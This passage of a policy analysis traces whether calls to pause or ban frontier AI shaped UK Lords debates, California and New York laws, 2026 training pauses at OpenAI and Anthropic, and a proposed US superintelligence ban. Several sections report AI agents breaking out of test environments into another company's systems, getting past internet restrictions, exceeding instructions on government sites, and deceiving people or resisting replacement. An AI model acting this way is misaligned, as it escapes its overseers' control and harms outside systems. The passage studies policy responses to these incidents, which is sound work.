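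Officials probably kept citing the warning for longer than the pause letter because it is easier to use. A speaker can read it out in full in ten seconds and name the company heads who signed it, without having to defend a six-month pause that never happened. More than two and a half years after the warning's release, Goldsmith was still describing it as a letter that experts had "recently" signed. The pause letter got most of its official attention while it was news, from senators and from the MEPs who answered it.

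Peers also combined one text's warning with another's demand. In the January 2026 debate recorded by Hansard (2026), the official report of Parliament's proceedings, Fairfax and Goldsmith quoted the extinction warning to show that the danger was real, then asked the government to support a prohibition on superintelligence. The October 2025 statement had called for the same prohibition, but neither man mentioned it. Goldsmith also used the 2023 letter as evidence of the danger. He told the committee that it called for a moratorium on the next generation of AI, but did not ask for one himself.

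Clement-Jones told the Lords that he had joined the Global Call for AI Red Lines, and that it wanted to prohibit superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" and "strong public buy-in". Those conditions come from the Statement on Superintelligence, which appeared a month after the Red Lines appeal. The close match is strong evidence that the statement influenced his wording, but someone counting citations by name would credit the Red Lines appeal.

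### ControlAI and the House of Lords

Much of this activity in the Lords had a common source in ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. Fairfax thanked the group for helping him prepare his speech of 8 January, and Ritchie thanked its advisers for their briefings. Three weeks later Lord Hunt, a Labour peer, opened a debate on an international moratorium on superintelligent AI, and he and Foster also thanked the group (Hansard, 2026). The four peers' similar arguments are therefore not independent evidence.

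ControlAI also collects legislators' support. Clement-Jones said that more than 100 parliamentarians from different parties backed its British campaign, which proposes to:

- ban the deliberate development of superintelligence
- prohibit dangerous capabilities
- make developers demonstrate safety before deployment
- license advanced AI

Parliament has 650 MPs and more than 800 peers, so 100 supporters would be about 7% of the membership. Their support matters more than 100 signatures on a public letter because members of either house can question ministers. The Lords discussed superintelligence three times in January 2026, including a short exchange on 26 January that Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026) summarises. Both peers who opened the longer debates thanked ControlAI, so its influence on the official agenda is better documented than that of any open letter in the Lords,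 though either peer might have asked for a debate without its help.

The debate of 29 January tested the demand unusually directly, because Hunt's question to the government was about a moratorium. Ten peers spoke besides the minister. Five favoured a moratorium or prohibition: Hunt, Foster, Clement-Jones, Lord Strasburger and the Bishop of Hereford. Four opposed one or argued against suppressing the technology. Baroness Neville-Jones thought a moratorium highly desirable but impossible in the short term while Donald Trump was president.

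The main disagreement was over enforcement. Hunt pointed to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which more than 98% of countries have ratified, and Clement-Jones to the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer. Lord Markham, a Conservative, replied that North Korea had obtained nuclear weapons even though they require huge, visible facilities, and that superintelligent AI would be easier to build and hide. He feared that a one-sided moratorium would let North Korea or al-Qaeda build superintelligent AI first.

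Goldsmith had offered an answer on 8 January, arguing that governments could monitor the most advanced AI because it depends on chips that only a scarce supply of machines can make, and companies install those chips in enormous data centres. His argument is stronger than Markham's for frontier training as it works today, which takes tens of thousands of chips and is beyond any terrorist group. Markham's objection would be stronger if training became much cheaper. It also applies to a one-sided moratorium, whereas Hunt had asked about an international one.

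Some opponents of a moratorium wanted a milder rule. Lord Tarassenko thought a moratorium unenforceable, but asked ministers to consult on giving the AI Security Institute a basis in law and on requiring companies to open their models for testing. This is consistent with the idea that radical demands make moderate ones more acceptable. But the reason he gave was the institute's reliance on voluntary agreements, and he could have made the same proposal in any debate on AI.

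The government made no concessions to either side. On 8 January its spokesman, Lord Leong, said safety "is not about stopping progress" and that regulators should deal with most AI at the point of use. On 29 January Baroness Lloyd, the minister, said the AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 models, which she called "the best way to proceed". She would not speculate about legislation and did not address the moratorium in her reply.

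### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 is one of the few binding rules whose official paperwork cites any of these texts. The governor signed it in September 2025, after vetoing the stricter SB 1047. *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes the bill's requirements as they stood less than three weeks before the signing.

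The full duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and had over $500 million in revenue the previous year. They must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Developers must also publish a report for each new model summarising their risk assessments.

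Developers must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days. If people are in imminent danger, developers must alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The law also protects employees who report catastrophic risks.

The law sets no safety standard of its own. Suppose a company's framework says it will release a model unless tests show that the model can design a new pathogen from start to finish. The company would comply by publishing and following that threshold, even if it were a poor one. An earlier version of the law, which the same committee analysed in *CalCompute* (2025), would have required independent audits from 2030. Independent auditing was one of the 2023 letter's main proposals. By September, lawmakers had removed the audit requirement and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

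Both analyses cite the extinction warning in one paragraph of background about losing control of AI. Staff first describe experiments in which models deceived people or resisted replacement, and note that experts disagree about how serious the risk is. They then say that loss of control was one of the concerns that led several hundred experts to sign the warning. The staff name a different source for the bill's content, the report of a working group that Governor Newsom set up after vetoing SB 1047. A press release on the California State Senate website gives a third source, companies' voluntary safety commitments, which it says the bill turns into law.

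### The trail behind SB 53

SB 53 has a stronger link to the extinction warning through SB 1047, which a count of citations in the SB 53 documents would miss. The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm co-sponsored SB 1047, and the bill's veto led to the working group whose recommendations SB 53 puts into effect. If there is a one-in-five chance that SB 1047 needed the warning, and a four-in-five chance that SB 53 needed SB 1047, then multiplying them gives a 16% chance that the warning was necessary for SB 53 by this route. Both inputs are guesses, and the sentence in the SB 53 analyses would hardly change them, because staff could have written it about any bill on AI risk.

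SB 1047 also came closest of these Californian bills to the 2023 letter's demand. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) describes the March 2024 draft, which required a developer to decide, before training a model above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, whether it could reasonably rule out dangerous capabilities, such as substantial help with making weapons that cause mass casualties. A developer that could not rule them out had to adopt safeguards, and could not start training if an unreasonable risk remained.

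The committee's staff quoted the 2023 letter at length in the same document, including its demand for a pause and its principle that developers should build powerful AI only once they are confident that its risks are manageable. The draft's safety test resembles that principle, but the staff used the letter to show that regulation was urgent. They did not attribute any clause to it, and they attributed the compute threshold to President Biden's executive order. The citation of the extinction warning is even weaker evidence of outside influence, because the group that published the warning was connected to one of the bill's sponsors.

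California's legislature had also addressed catastrophic AI risk years before the letter. In 2018 it endorsed the Asilomar Principles, 23 guidelines that AI researchers and others had drawn up the year before. They include a warning that AI's risks could be "catastrophic or existential".

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) opens with a letter in which current and former employees of AI companies warn of human extinction. A search for "extinction" would also find this document, but it doesn't belong in the count because the letter is neither the May 2023 warning nor a call for a pause.

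### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act provides less evidence of citation. The original bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act*, had no findings, the clauses in which American legislators explain why a law is needed. The replacement, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has at least ten. In the closing findings, the legislature says that reporting will let the government notice if models develop threatening capabilities, and that it wants "more transparency" and due care from developers. Those findings don't mention any call to pause or prohibit frontier AI. A press release by the bill's Senate sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, on the New York State Senate website links to OpenAI and Microsoft documents on the misuse of AI, and to OpenAI's safety report on two of its models.

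The law resembles SB 53 but is stricter in places. According to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, instead of SB 53's 15 days, and must describe their safety plans in detail. A new office in the state's financial regulator, funded by fees on developers, enforces the law, writes further rules and publishes a yearly report.

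Those findings don't cite the calls, but this is only weak evidence that the calls had no influence. Legislators usually justify a law by the harm it prevents rather than by who campaigned for it, and a sponsor whose bill faced opposition from AI companies would have good reason to cite the companies' own reports instead of a demand to stop their work.

### Quotations in support of settled views

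Fairfax's speeches show the opposite error, where a quotation makes a text look more influential than it was. In the debate of 24 July 2023 (Hansard, 2023), he read out the extinction warning and said that "as a result" many governments and international bodies, including the EU and the UN, were suddenly waking up to the threat. Legislators rarely make such a causal claim on the official record. But he had no inside knowledge of those bodies, and the EU had proposed its AI law two years earlier.

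Fairfax can't have got his opinion from the warning either, because he told the Lords in 2026 that he had first spoken there about the dangers of AI in his twenties, after reading a book called *The Silicon Idol*. In 2023 he recalled that forty years earlier people who said such things were called fruitcakes and Luddites, "but no longer". Max Tegmark has argued that the 2023 letter made it safe to voice these fears, but Fairfax attributed the change mainly to ten years of progress in machine learning.

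Quoting a warning is only weak evidence that it persuaded a legislator whose earlier views are unknown. Suppose 60% of peers whom the warning had persuaded would quote it in a debate on AI risk, as would 50% of peers who already agreed with it. The likelihood ratio is 1.2, so a quotation would raise a 10% prior probability that the warning persuaded the speaker to about 12%. A speech from before the warning in which the same peer dismissed the danger would be much stronger evidence.

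In a speech printed in the Congressional Record for 25 February 2026, Senator Sanders announced a bill to ban new AI data centres and said that "we need to slow down the development of AI". He cited none of the calls to pause or prohibit frontier AI. His reasons included lost jobs, children's mental health, electricity and water use, and the possibility that humans could lose control of AI. He said Geoffrey Hinton had told him this last risk was real. Hinton signed both the extinction warning and the Statement on Superintelligence, so their ideas may have reached Sanders in conversation, which a search of documents would not show.

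On 10 August, 13 days after the employees' statement *Pacing the Frontier* appeared, Sanders (2026) wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta and asked them to pause AI development. He told them that their own top scientists had called for "a pause button", which fits the statement, though he did not name it. Its signatories had asked the US government to support work on tools for slowing down, but Sanders used their warning to demand that the companies stop. He had already wanted a slowdown for at least five months, and the statement gave him a better argument for one.

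He also quoted the companies' conditional commitments to pause and told them to "stand by your words". The Anthropic commitment he quoted dated from 2023, and the company had dropped it the day before his February speech.

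## Training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

Eight days after Senator Sanders asked the company heads to pause, OpenAI announced that it had stopped some of its training for two weeks. This was the first time it had paused any development over safety concerns, Forlini reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). By the end of November, OpenAI had halted training again, and Anthropic had disclosed two slowdowns of its own.

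The companies paused different stages of training, and a lab can stop one stage while continuing the other. In pretraining, a model gains general knowledge by learning to predict the next fragment of text in an enormous collection of writing. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns high scores.

| Disclosed in 2026 | Company | What stopped | For how long | Stated purpose or reason |
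|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Securing research systems and extending monitoring |
| 18 August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | No end date | Gathering more evidence that its models behave as intended |
| 1 September | Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models; some cybersecurity tests | Several weeks, with some still paused | Adding monitoring and securing test environments |
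| 25–26 September | OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Until it had verified and tested a fix | An agent got past internet restrictions |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Better security and alignment |

### The proposals of June and July

Anthropic based its 4 June call for a coordinated way to pause on how fast its models were improving. One common measure is the length of task that a model can reliably complete, judged by how long the task takes a person. According to The Executive Brief's *Anthropic says slow AI sprints as it files a confidential IPO*, that length was doubling every seven months as of March 2025, and Anthropic now put the doubling time at about four months. Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, could manage four-minute tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6 could manage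 12-hour ones. That 180-fold increase took at most 27 months, whereas at the older rate it would have taken more than four years.

Anthropic accepted that bottlenecks might slow this down. It cited Amdahl's law, which says that the parts of a process that aren't sped up limit how much faster the whole process can get. If AI instantly did the work that takes up half of a research project's time, the project would still take half as long as before.

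The 2023 letter called for a "verifiable" pause but did not explain how to verify it. The oracore.dev opinion piece *Anthropic is right* reports that Anthropic wanted a mechanism to check whether rivals had really stopped, and that OpenAI responded that governments, not companies, should set the rules. The same month, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an international body that could slow frontier development if necessary, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*.

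Anthropic was also filing for a stock market listing around this time. The listing gave it a reason to look responsible, but a reason not to tell investors that its growth might have to stop.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Employees of the frontier companies published their statement on 28 July, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it within hours, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026).

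### The summer pauses

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that Astra, a model still in development, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework. Astra was not involved in the incident.

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models on research computers in any work where the models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It allowed each kind of work to resume after checking it. The two-week pause in reinforcement learning gave staff time to attack their own defences and extend their monitoring. Many Astra workloads were still on hold on 18 August because they did not yet meet the new security standard.

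Some of the changes increased the likelihood of later pauses. When the new monitoring system flags a probable breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

Four days before this announcement, Anthropic had said its most capable models would not need a pause as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. On 1 September, Anthropic disclosed that it had also paused some training, stopping higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks after its models took unauthorised actions during cybersecurity tests. Most of this work had resumed by the time of the disclosure, according to Axios'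 *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

Because Anthropic disclosed the incidents in late July, some training was probably still paused when it published its reassurance. The reassurance is compatible with the pause, because the report dealt with the growing abilities of Anthropic's models and the pause dealt with weak test environments. Outsiders learned of this pause only when most of it was over, so the companies may have paused training at other times without outsiders knowing.

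Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work, and they had to meet set criteria before returning to their old jobs. Nolan reports that these moves began in April, so neither the July incidents nor the employees' statement can have prompted them.

### September

Early in September, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and publicly warned about the dangers of AI. Members of Congress soon demanded action, and on 12 September Dario Amodei published his first essay on slowing down.

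In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind. First, AI progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. Second, he thought that a group of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's, but more capable, could do catastrophic damage. He wrote that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it.

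Amodei's plan had three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which Anthropic immediately committed to do. Second, companies in democracies would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with government help where the law prevented such agreements. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei specified that pacing meant taking enough time to make models safe and letting outsiders confirm it, rather than halting training.

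Elon Musk responded within an hour with "Dario is right." Altman followed at 12:30 p.m., and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wrote at 7 p.m. that the direction was correct but that "the details need working through". Berkowitz notes that Musk had not joined previous industry-wide calls for a slowdown, which must mean recent calls, since Musk signed the 2023 letter. Altman also told Fortune that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. That was more concrete than the three endorsements, though OpenAI may also have had other reasons for postponing a listing.

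Eight days after the essay, an OpenAI agent in training got past the restrictions meant to keep it off the live internet. OpenAI stopped that training run, and later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It said the pause would last until it had "validated that the gap is resolved" and tested the system further, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The company had approved the training run assuming that the model could not reach the internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded.

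News reports suggested different reasons for this halt. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) tied it to a disclosure, made hours earlier, that agents had exceeded their instructions on federal websites over the summer. But the explanation quoted by IANS concerns the gap in the internet restrictions, which fits the conditions OpenAI set for resuming. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) also linked the halt to the failure of OpenAI's security upgrades after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said it expected to have to "hit pause" again.

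### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model from November to January. The company had decided it needed better alignment and security, and the delay was mainly to give it time to improve the model's alignment and the protection of its weights, according to the passage of his announcement reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). No incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the decision. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from teams that make models more capable to safety projects (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

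Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a typical lead is three months, Anthropic was risking nearly half of it. He thought American companies were at most six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, so the same delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead.

Anthropic had gone public on 19 November, and its shares rose on the news of the pause, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026). The headline is misleading, because Anthropic delayed the start of training, not the release of a finished model. One day's trading is thin evidence, but it counts against the idea that a company's share price always falls when it slows down.

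Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make future models more capable, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. The wait is meant as a first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds ever better versions of itself.

If each new model took 90 days to produce the next one, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle to 104 days and reduce the number of generations in a year from about four to three and a half. The real effect would probably be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the previous model during the wait. But if faster AI progress cut a generation to 30 days, the same wait would lengthen the cycle by almost half.

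### Did the calls cause the pauses?

Some people in the industry credited the employees' statement with the pauses. Nolan reports that Roon, a pseudonymous commentator who many believe is an OpenAI researcher, greeted the summer pauses with "Pacing the frontier success story?" But Roon added that next time the companies should slow down before anything went wrong, conceding that the incidents had come first. The pauses also had several other possible causes.

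| Possible cause | OpenAI, summer | OpenAI, September | Anthropic, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident at the company | Yes | Yes | No, according to Amodei |
| The company's own rules | Yes, for Astra | Approval rested on a false assumption | None that clearly required a delay |
| Pressure from staff | Safety leaders leaving; the July statement | The same, plus Coxon's warning | The same |
| Elections and threatened laws | Little sign | Midterms five weeks away | New Congress due in January |

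The Hugging Face incident and OpenAI's own rules are enough to explain the company's summer pause. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development if a model reaches the Critical level, whether or not the company plans to release it. That rule predates the employees' statement by more than a year. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but that the incident had made the work more urgent. Condon dates the first halt to July, after OpenAI disclosed the attack, so the employees' statement, published on 28 July, had little time to cause it.

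A prior of 10% that the statement was necessary for the summer pause seems reasonable. The chance that OpenAI would have begun restricting its research immediately after the incident might be 20% if the statement was necessary and 70% if it wasn't. OpenAI did so, which lowers the probability that the statement was necessary to about 3%. Roon's remark might raise it to 5%, since someone in his position would be somewhat more likely to credit the statement if it had mattered.

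The statement might still have affected the length of the pause or how OpenAI described it. OpenAI called the pause "pacing", the word the employees had used, and Pachocki, who had signed the statement, told reporters that labs and countries needed tools for coordinating "this sort of pacing". The shared wording is good evidence that the statement influenced the announcement, but much weaker evidence that it influenced the decision.

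The statement was itself a form of staff pressure, so the two are hard to separate. Unlike most signatories of the 2023 letter, its signers built the models and could leave their companies. Several of OpenAI's safety leaders had recently left, including Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety nonprofit, told Axios that even more researchers would have left without a pause. This was a guess, but the threat of departures would have existed even without the statement.

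The September halt also had an obvious trigger, a second escape after OpenAI had supposedly repaired its defences. The incident seems to have done less harm than the July attack, but a repeat failure would worry a company more than the direct damage would suggest. That could explain the breadth of the halt, even if Altman was also more willing to stop because he had publicly agreed two weeks earlier that AI development needed pacing. President Trump was not pressing for a halt, and told reporters that week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

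Anthropic's November delay is a better test because it had no immediate trigger. The incidents may still have mattered, since Amodei had argued in September that those at OpenAI should change how every company behaved. Anthropic's policy does not seem to have required the delay. Under that policy, the company promises to delay when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, but Amodei described the race as close.

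Politics is a stronger rival explanation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents Anthropic's voluntary steps as a "demonstration of our belief" in five principles for a federal law. A company that wants to shape a law has good reason to show that its proposals are workable. Control of Congress was about to change, and Lotz reports that calls for new restrictions were building. Anthropic also faced growing criticism from AI safety advocates who had once been its closest allies.

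The prior probability that the employees' statement was necessary for this delay can again be 10%. The absence of an incident perhaps doubles the odds, because a company would be more likely to delay without one if an appeal had changed its thinking. But Amodei gave two reasons for pacing in September, and the statement was not among them. The chance that he would leave it out might be 50% if it was necessary and 80% if it wasn't. Together, these adjustments bring the probability to about 12%, which is higher than for OpenAI's summer pause but still low.

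Amodei also signed the statement, so both his signature and the delay could have come from concerns he already had. Minutes from Anthropic's October and November meetings would help, especially if they recorded a plan to start pretraining on time and then the argument that changed it. They might also show whether the company would have been ready to start in November anyway, since a lab running late for ordinary reasons could easily describe the delay as caution.

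The evidence that the 2023 letter led to the delay is even weaker. Amodei linked to the letter in his September essay and wrote that the idea of pausing or slowing AI "made little sense back then", which is an explicit rejection by the grading used for official documents. He had a reason to defend Anthropic's choice not to pause in 2023, but nothing in his account suggests that the letter led to the delay.

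### How far the pauses met the 2023 letter

The letter asked all labs to stop together for at least six months. Anthropic's six-week pause was about a quarter of that length, and OpenAI's two-week pause about a twelfth. OpenAI also held back its largest planned run without giving an end date, so that hold could have lasted longer, but it continued smaller-scale training. Each company chose its own dates and scope. Musk and Hassabis had endorsed Amodei's essay in posts that did not commit their companies to a pause.

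Anthropic's delay came closest to the letter's demand because it concerned the next, more powerful generation of models. OpenAI's summer pause mainly covered reinforcement learning, and OpenAI did not mention stopping pretraining in its announcement. Anthropic's delay was also easier to check in principle, since by November the company had outside evaluators working inside it.

Like the letter, the pauses did not restrict existing products. Anthropic's current models stayed available, and OpenAI kept working on its products during the summer pause. Both companies were also slowing the release of some new models, but Axios wrote on 1 September that "neither is stopping".

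### Is pacing enough?

Amodei wrote in his November essay that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". He did not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, thought the technology's benefits were great, and believed that people could build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. The same day, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called it imperative to keep building smarter AI, while proposing limits on how far superintelligence should surpass people.

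He objected to a pause in 2023 because he thought researchers would have had little to do with the time. Models were then too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own, so studying their dangers was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argued that researchers could learn a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

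This is a reasonable argument about laboratory research, but the letter also proposed work that did not need more capable models, such as setting up outside audits and new regulators. Amodei's plan now relies on similar institutions. If companies and governments had built them in 2023, evaluators might already have been inside the labs when the 2026 incidents happened.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, thought the company's August pause was a good sign. In her view, pacing means taking "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards rather than waiting for a fixed period. Altman objected to the six-month pause on much the same grounds when he testified to the Senate in 2023. But labs usually judge for themselves when they have taken enough time. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, told Nolan that the pauses were a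 good first step but that the world needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". He also thought serious preventive controls were still missing.

Zvi Mowshowitz objects to Anthropic's whole strategy. The company argues that leading the field with good safety practices pushes its rivals to adopt them, which Amodei calls a race to the top. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that a leading company also pushes its rivals to build superintelligence faster, and that Anthropic's safety standards are "still woefully inadequate". He notes that Amodei accepts that a company can set an example from second place. This weakens the case for staying in front, though Amodei thinks a leader's example has more force. Mowshowitz supports much of the legislation that Amodei proposes, so they disagree more about what Anthropic should do than about what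 governments should require.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when AI above a given level of capability is developed in a country or worldwide. How much one company's delay slows the field depends on its lead. Suppose Anthropic would reach some level four weeks before its nearest rival, but delays by six weeks. The United States would then reach that level only four weeks later, when the rival does. If Anthropic's lead were three months, the same delay would set the United States back the full six weeks. A delay by a company in second place might not change the date at all.

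In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but asks why the company that is winning should set the speed. He points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares while telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. His objection applies even if Amodei is sincere, because Amodei still has shareholders and the company can end a voluntary pause whenever it wants.

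*Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes Amodei's call for legislation "blocking the training or deployment" of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Such a law would impose a conditional pause. In February, Anthropic had abandoned its own general promise of this kind because it did not want to stop alone. A law that also bound its American competitors would remove much of that objection.

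## Governments' answers in autumn 2026

Amodei wanted a law that would bind Anthropic's American competitors too. On 23 September 2026, eleven days after his first essay, two members of Congress introduced a bill that would pause AI development at all of these companies. That afternoon, he and Sam Altman asked the UN Security Council for common safety rules. President Trump's science adviser told the council that worries about AI were no reason to pause it.

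### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced their bill on 3 September, before publishing its text. The Senate version, S. 5493, would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence issued rules.

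According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill would prohibit anyone from building or deploying superintelligence. It defines superintelligence as a system that either outperforms people at most mental tasks or in most fields, or could devise and carry out a plan to destroy humanity or strip it of power.

The sponsors had first proposed a lower bar. Sanders and Casar's summary from the day of the announcement, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. The bill instead required systems to beat human performance on most tasks. This brought it closer to the Future of Life Institute's idea of superintelligence, which has to outperform all humans. But "human performance" could still mean the level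 of an average adult or of the best expert in each field, and AI would reach the average adult's level much sooner.

The pause would start immediately and apply to systems whose training took at least 10<sup>25</sup> operations. That is the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and about half of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. The pause would end when the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. From then on, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. The company would also have to submit a plan before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

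A pause that lasts until an agency is ready could be long. Two years after the EU's AI Act entered into force, the unit that evaluates models for the EU had 36 staff. The president could also end the pause early by rushing out lenient rules, or prolong it by leaving posts empty.

The permanent ban also covers systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, and a system would need only one of them to be illegal. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) and Roll Call between them describe five:

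- automating or greatly accelerating AI research
- getting around restrictions to hack into computers
- helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceiving humans
- modifying its own functions

Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues that this clause would outlaw models already in use. Its best evidence is the sponsors' statement in their press release that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". The clause applies to anyone who develops, possesses, funds or deploys such a system, even inside a company. Read literally, it would permanently ban most of the models covered by the temporary pause, making the pause almost redundant. Casar probably intended something narrower, since he told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs. Setting a threshold for each trait, such as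 how much a system may speed up research, would bring the text closer to that intention.

People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolving the company. The criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. An engineer who went ahead with a training run knowing that it could well produce a model able to deceive people might therefore be guilty, even if she had hoped that it wouldn't.

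The bill would also commit the United States to seeking a worldwide ban through international agreements, coordination with allies and export controls. The new department would work on this with the State Department. But the pause at home would not require an agreement abroad, and Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, objected to that.

### How the bill compares with the calls

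| | 2023 letter | October 2025 statement | Sanders-Casar bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| What pauses | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Nothing | Work on systems trained with 10<sup>25</sup> operations or more |
| For how long | At least six months | – | Until the department is staffed and has set rules |
| What is prohibited | Nothing | Superintelligence | Superintelligence and systems with a precursor trait |
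| What ends the prohibition | – | Scientific consensus on safety and strong public buy-in | Nothing; it is permanent |
| Who enforces it | Governments, if labs fail to act | Unstated | A federal department and the criminal courts |

The bill therefore included the main demands of both calls, in a stricter form. The October 2025 statement's conditions would be met if scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe and the public wanted it, but under the bill superintelligence would stay illegal until Congress changed the law.

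That difference lost the bill the support of at least one signatory of the 2023 letter. Marcus, the psychologist who had testified beside Altman in 2023, wrote in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026) that a temporary pause might be needed, perhaps for years, and that the country certainly needed an AI agency. He opposed the bill because its ban was permanent and unilateral. He was responding to the announcement, which set a lower bar for superintelligence than the final text did, but the ban in the final text was still permanent and unilateral.

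In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced S. 4214, a moratorium on building AI data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee (U.S. Congress, 2026). Sanders had cited none of the calls when he described his plan to the Senate in February. Similar demands can have separate origins, but his office certainly knew of both calls, because a draft dated the day before the bill's introduction quotes the main demands of the 2023 letter and the October 2025 statement in its findings (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026).

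Under the grading used earlier for official documents, this counts as "use as evidence", because the bill would have stopped companies from building data centres rather than from training models. Sanders asked companies to pause AI development in August and proposed a prohibition in September, but his September announcement cites neither call. The summary by Sanders and Casar uses the word "prohibition", as the October 2025 statement does, but not the statement's more distinctive phrase, "strong public buy-in".

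### Milder proposals in Washington

On the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill, Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat from New Jersey, and Mike Lawler, a Republican from New York, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act. It would direct NIST, the US standards agency, to publish guidelines on how organisations can safely deploy AI agents. Common Dreams notes that the guidelines would be voluntary.

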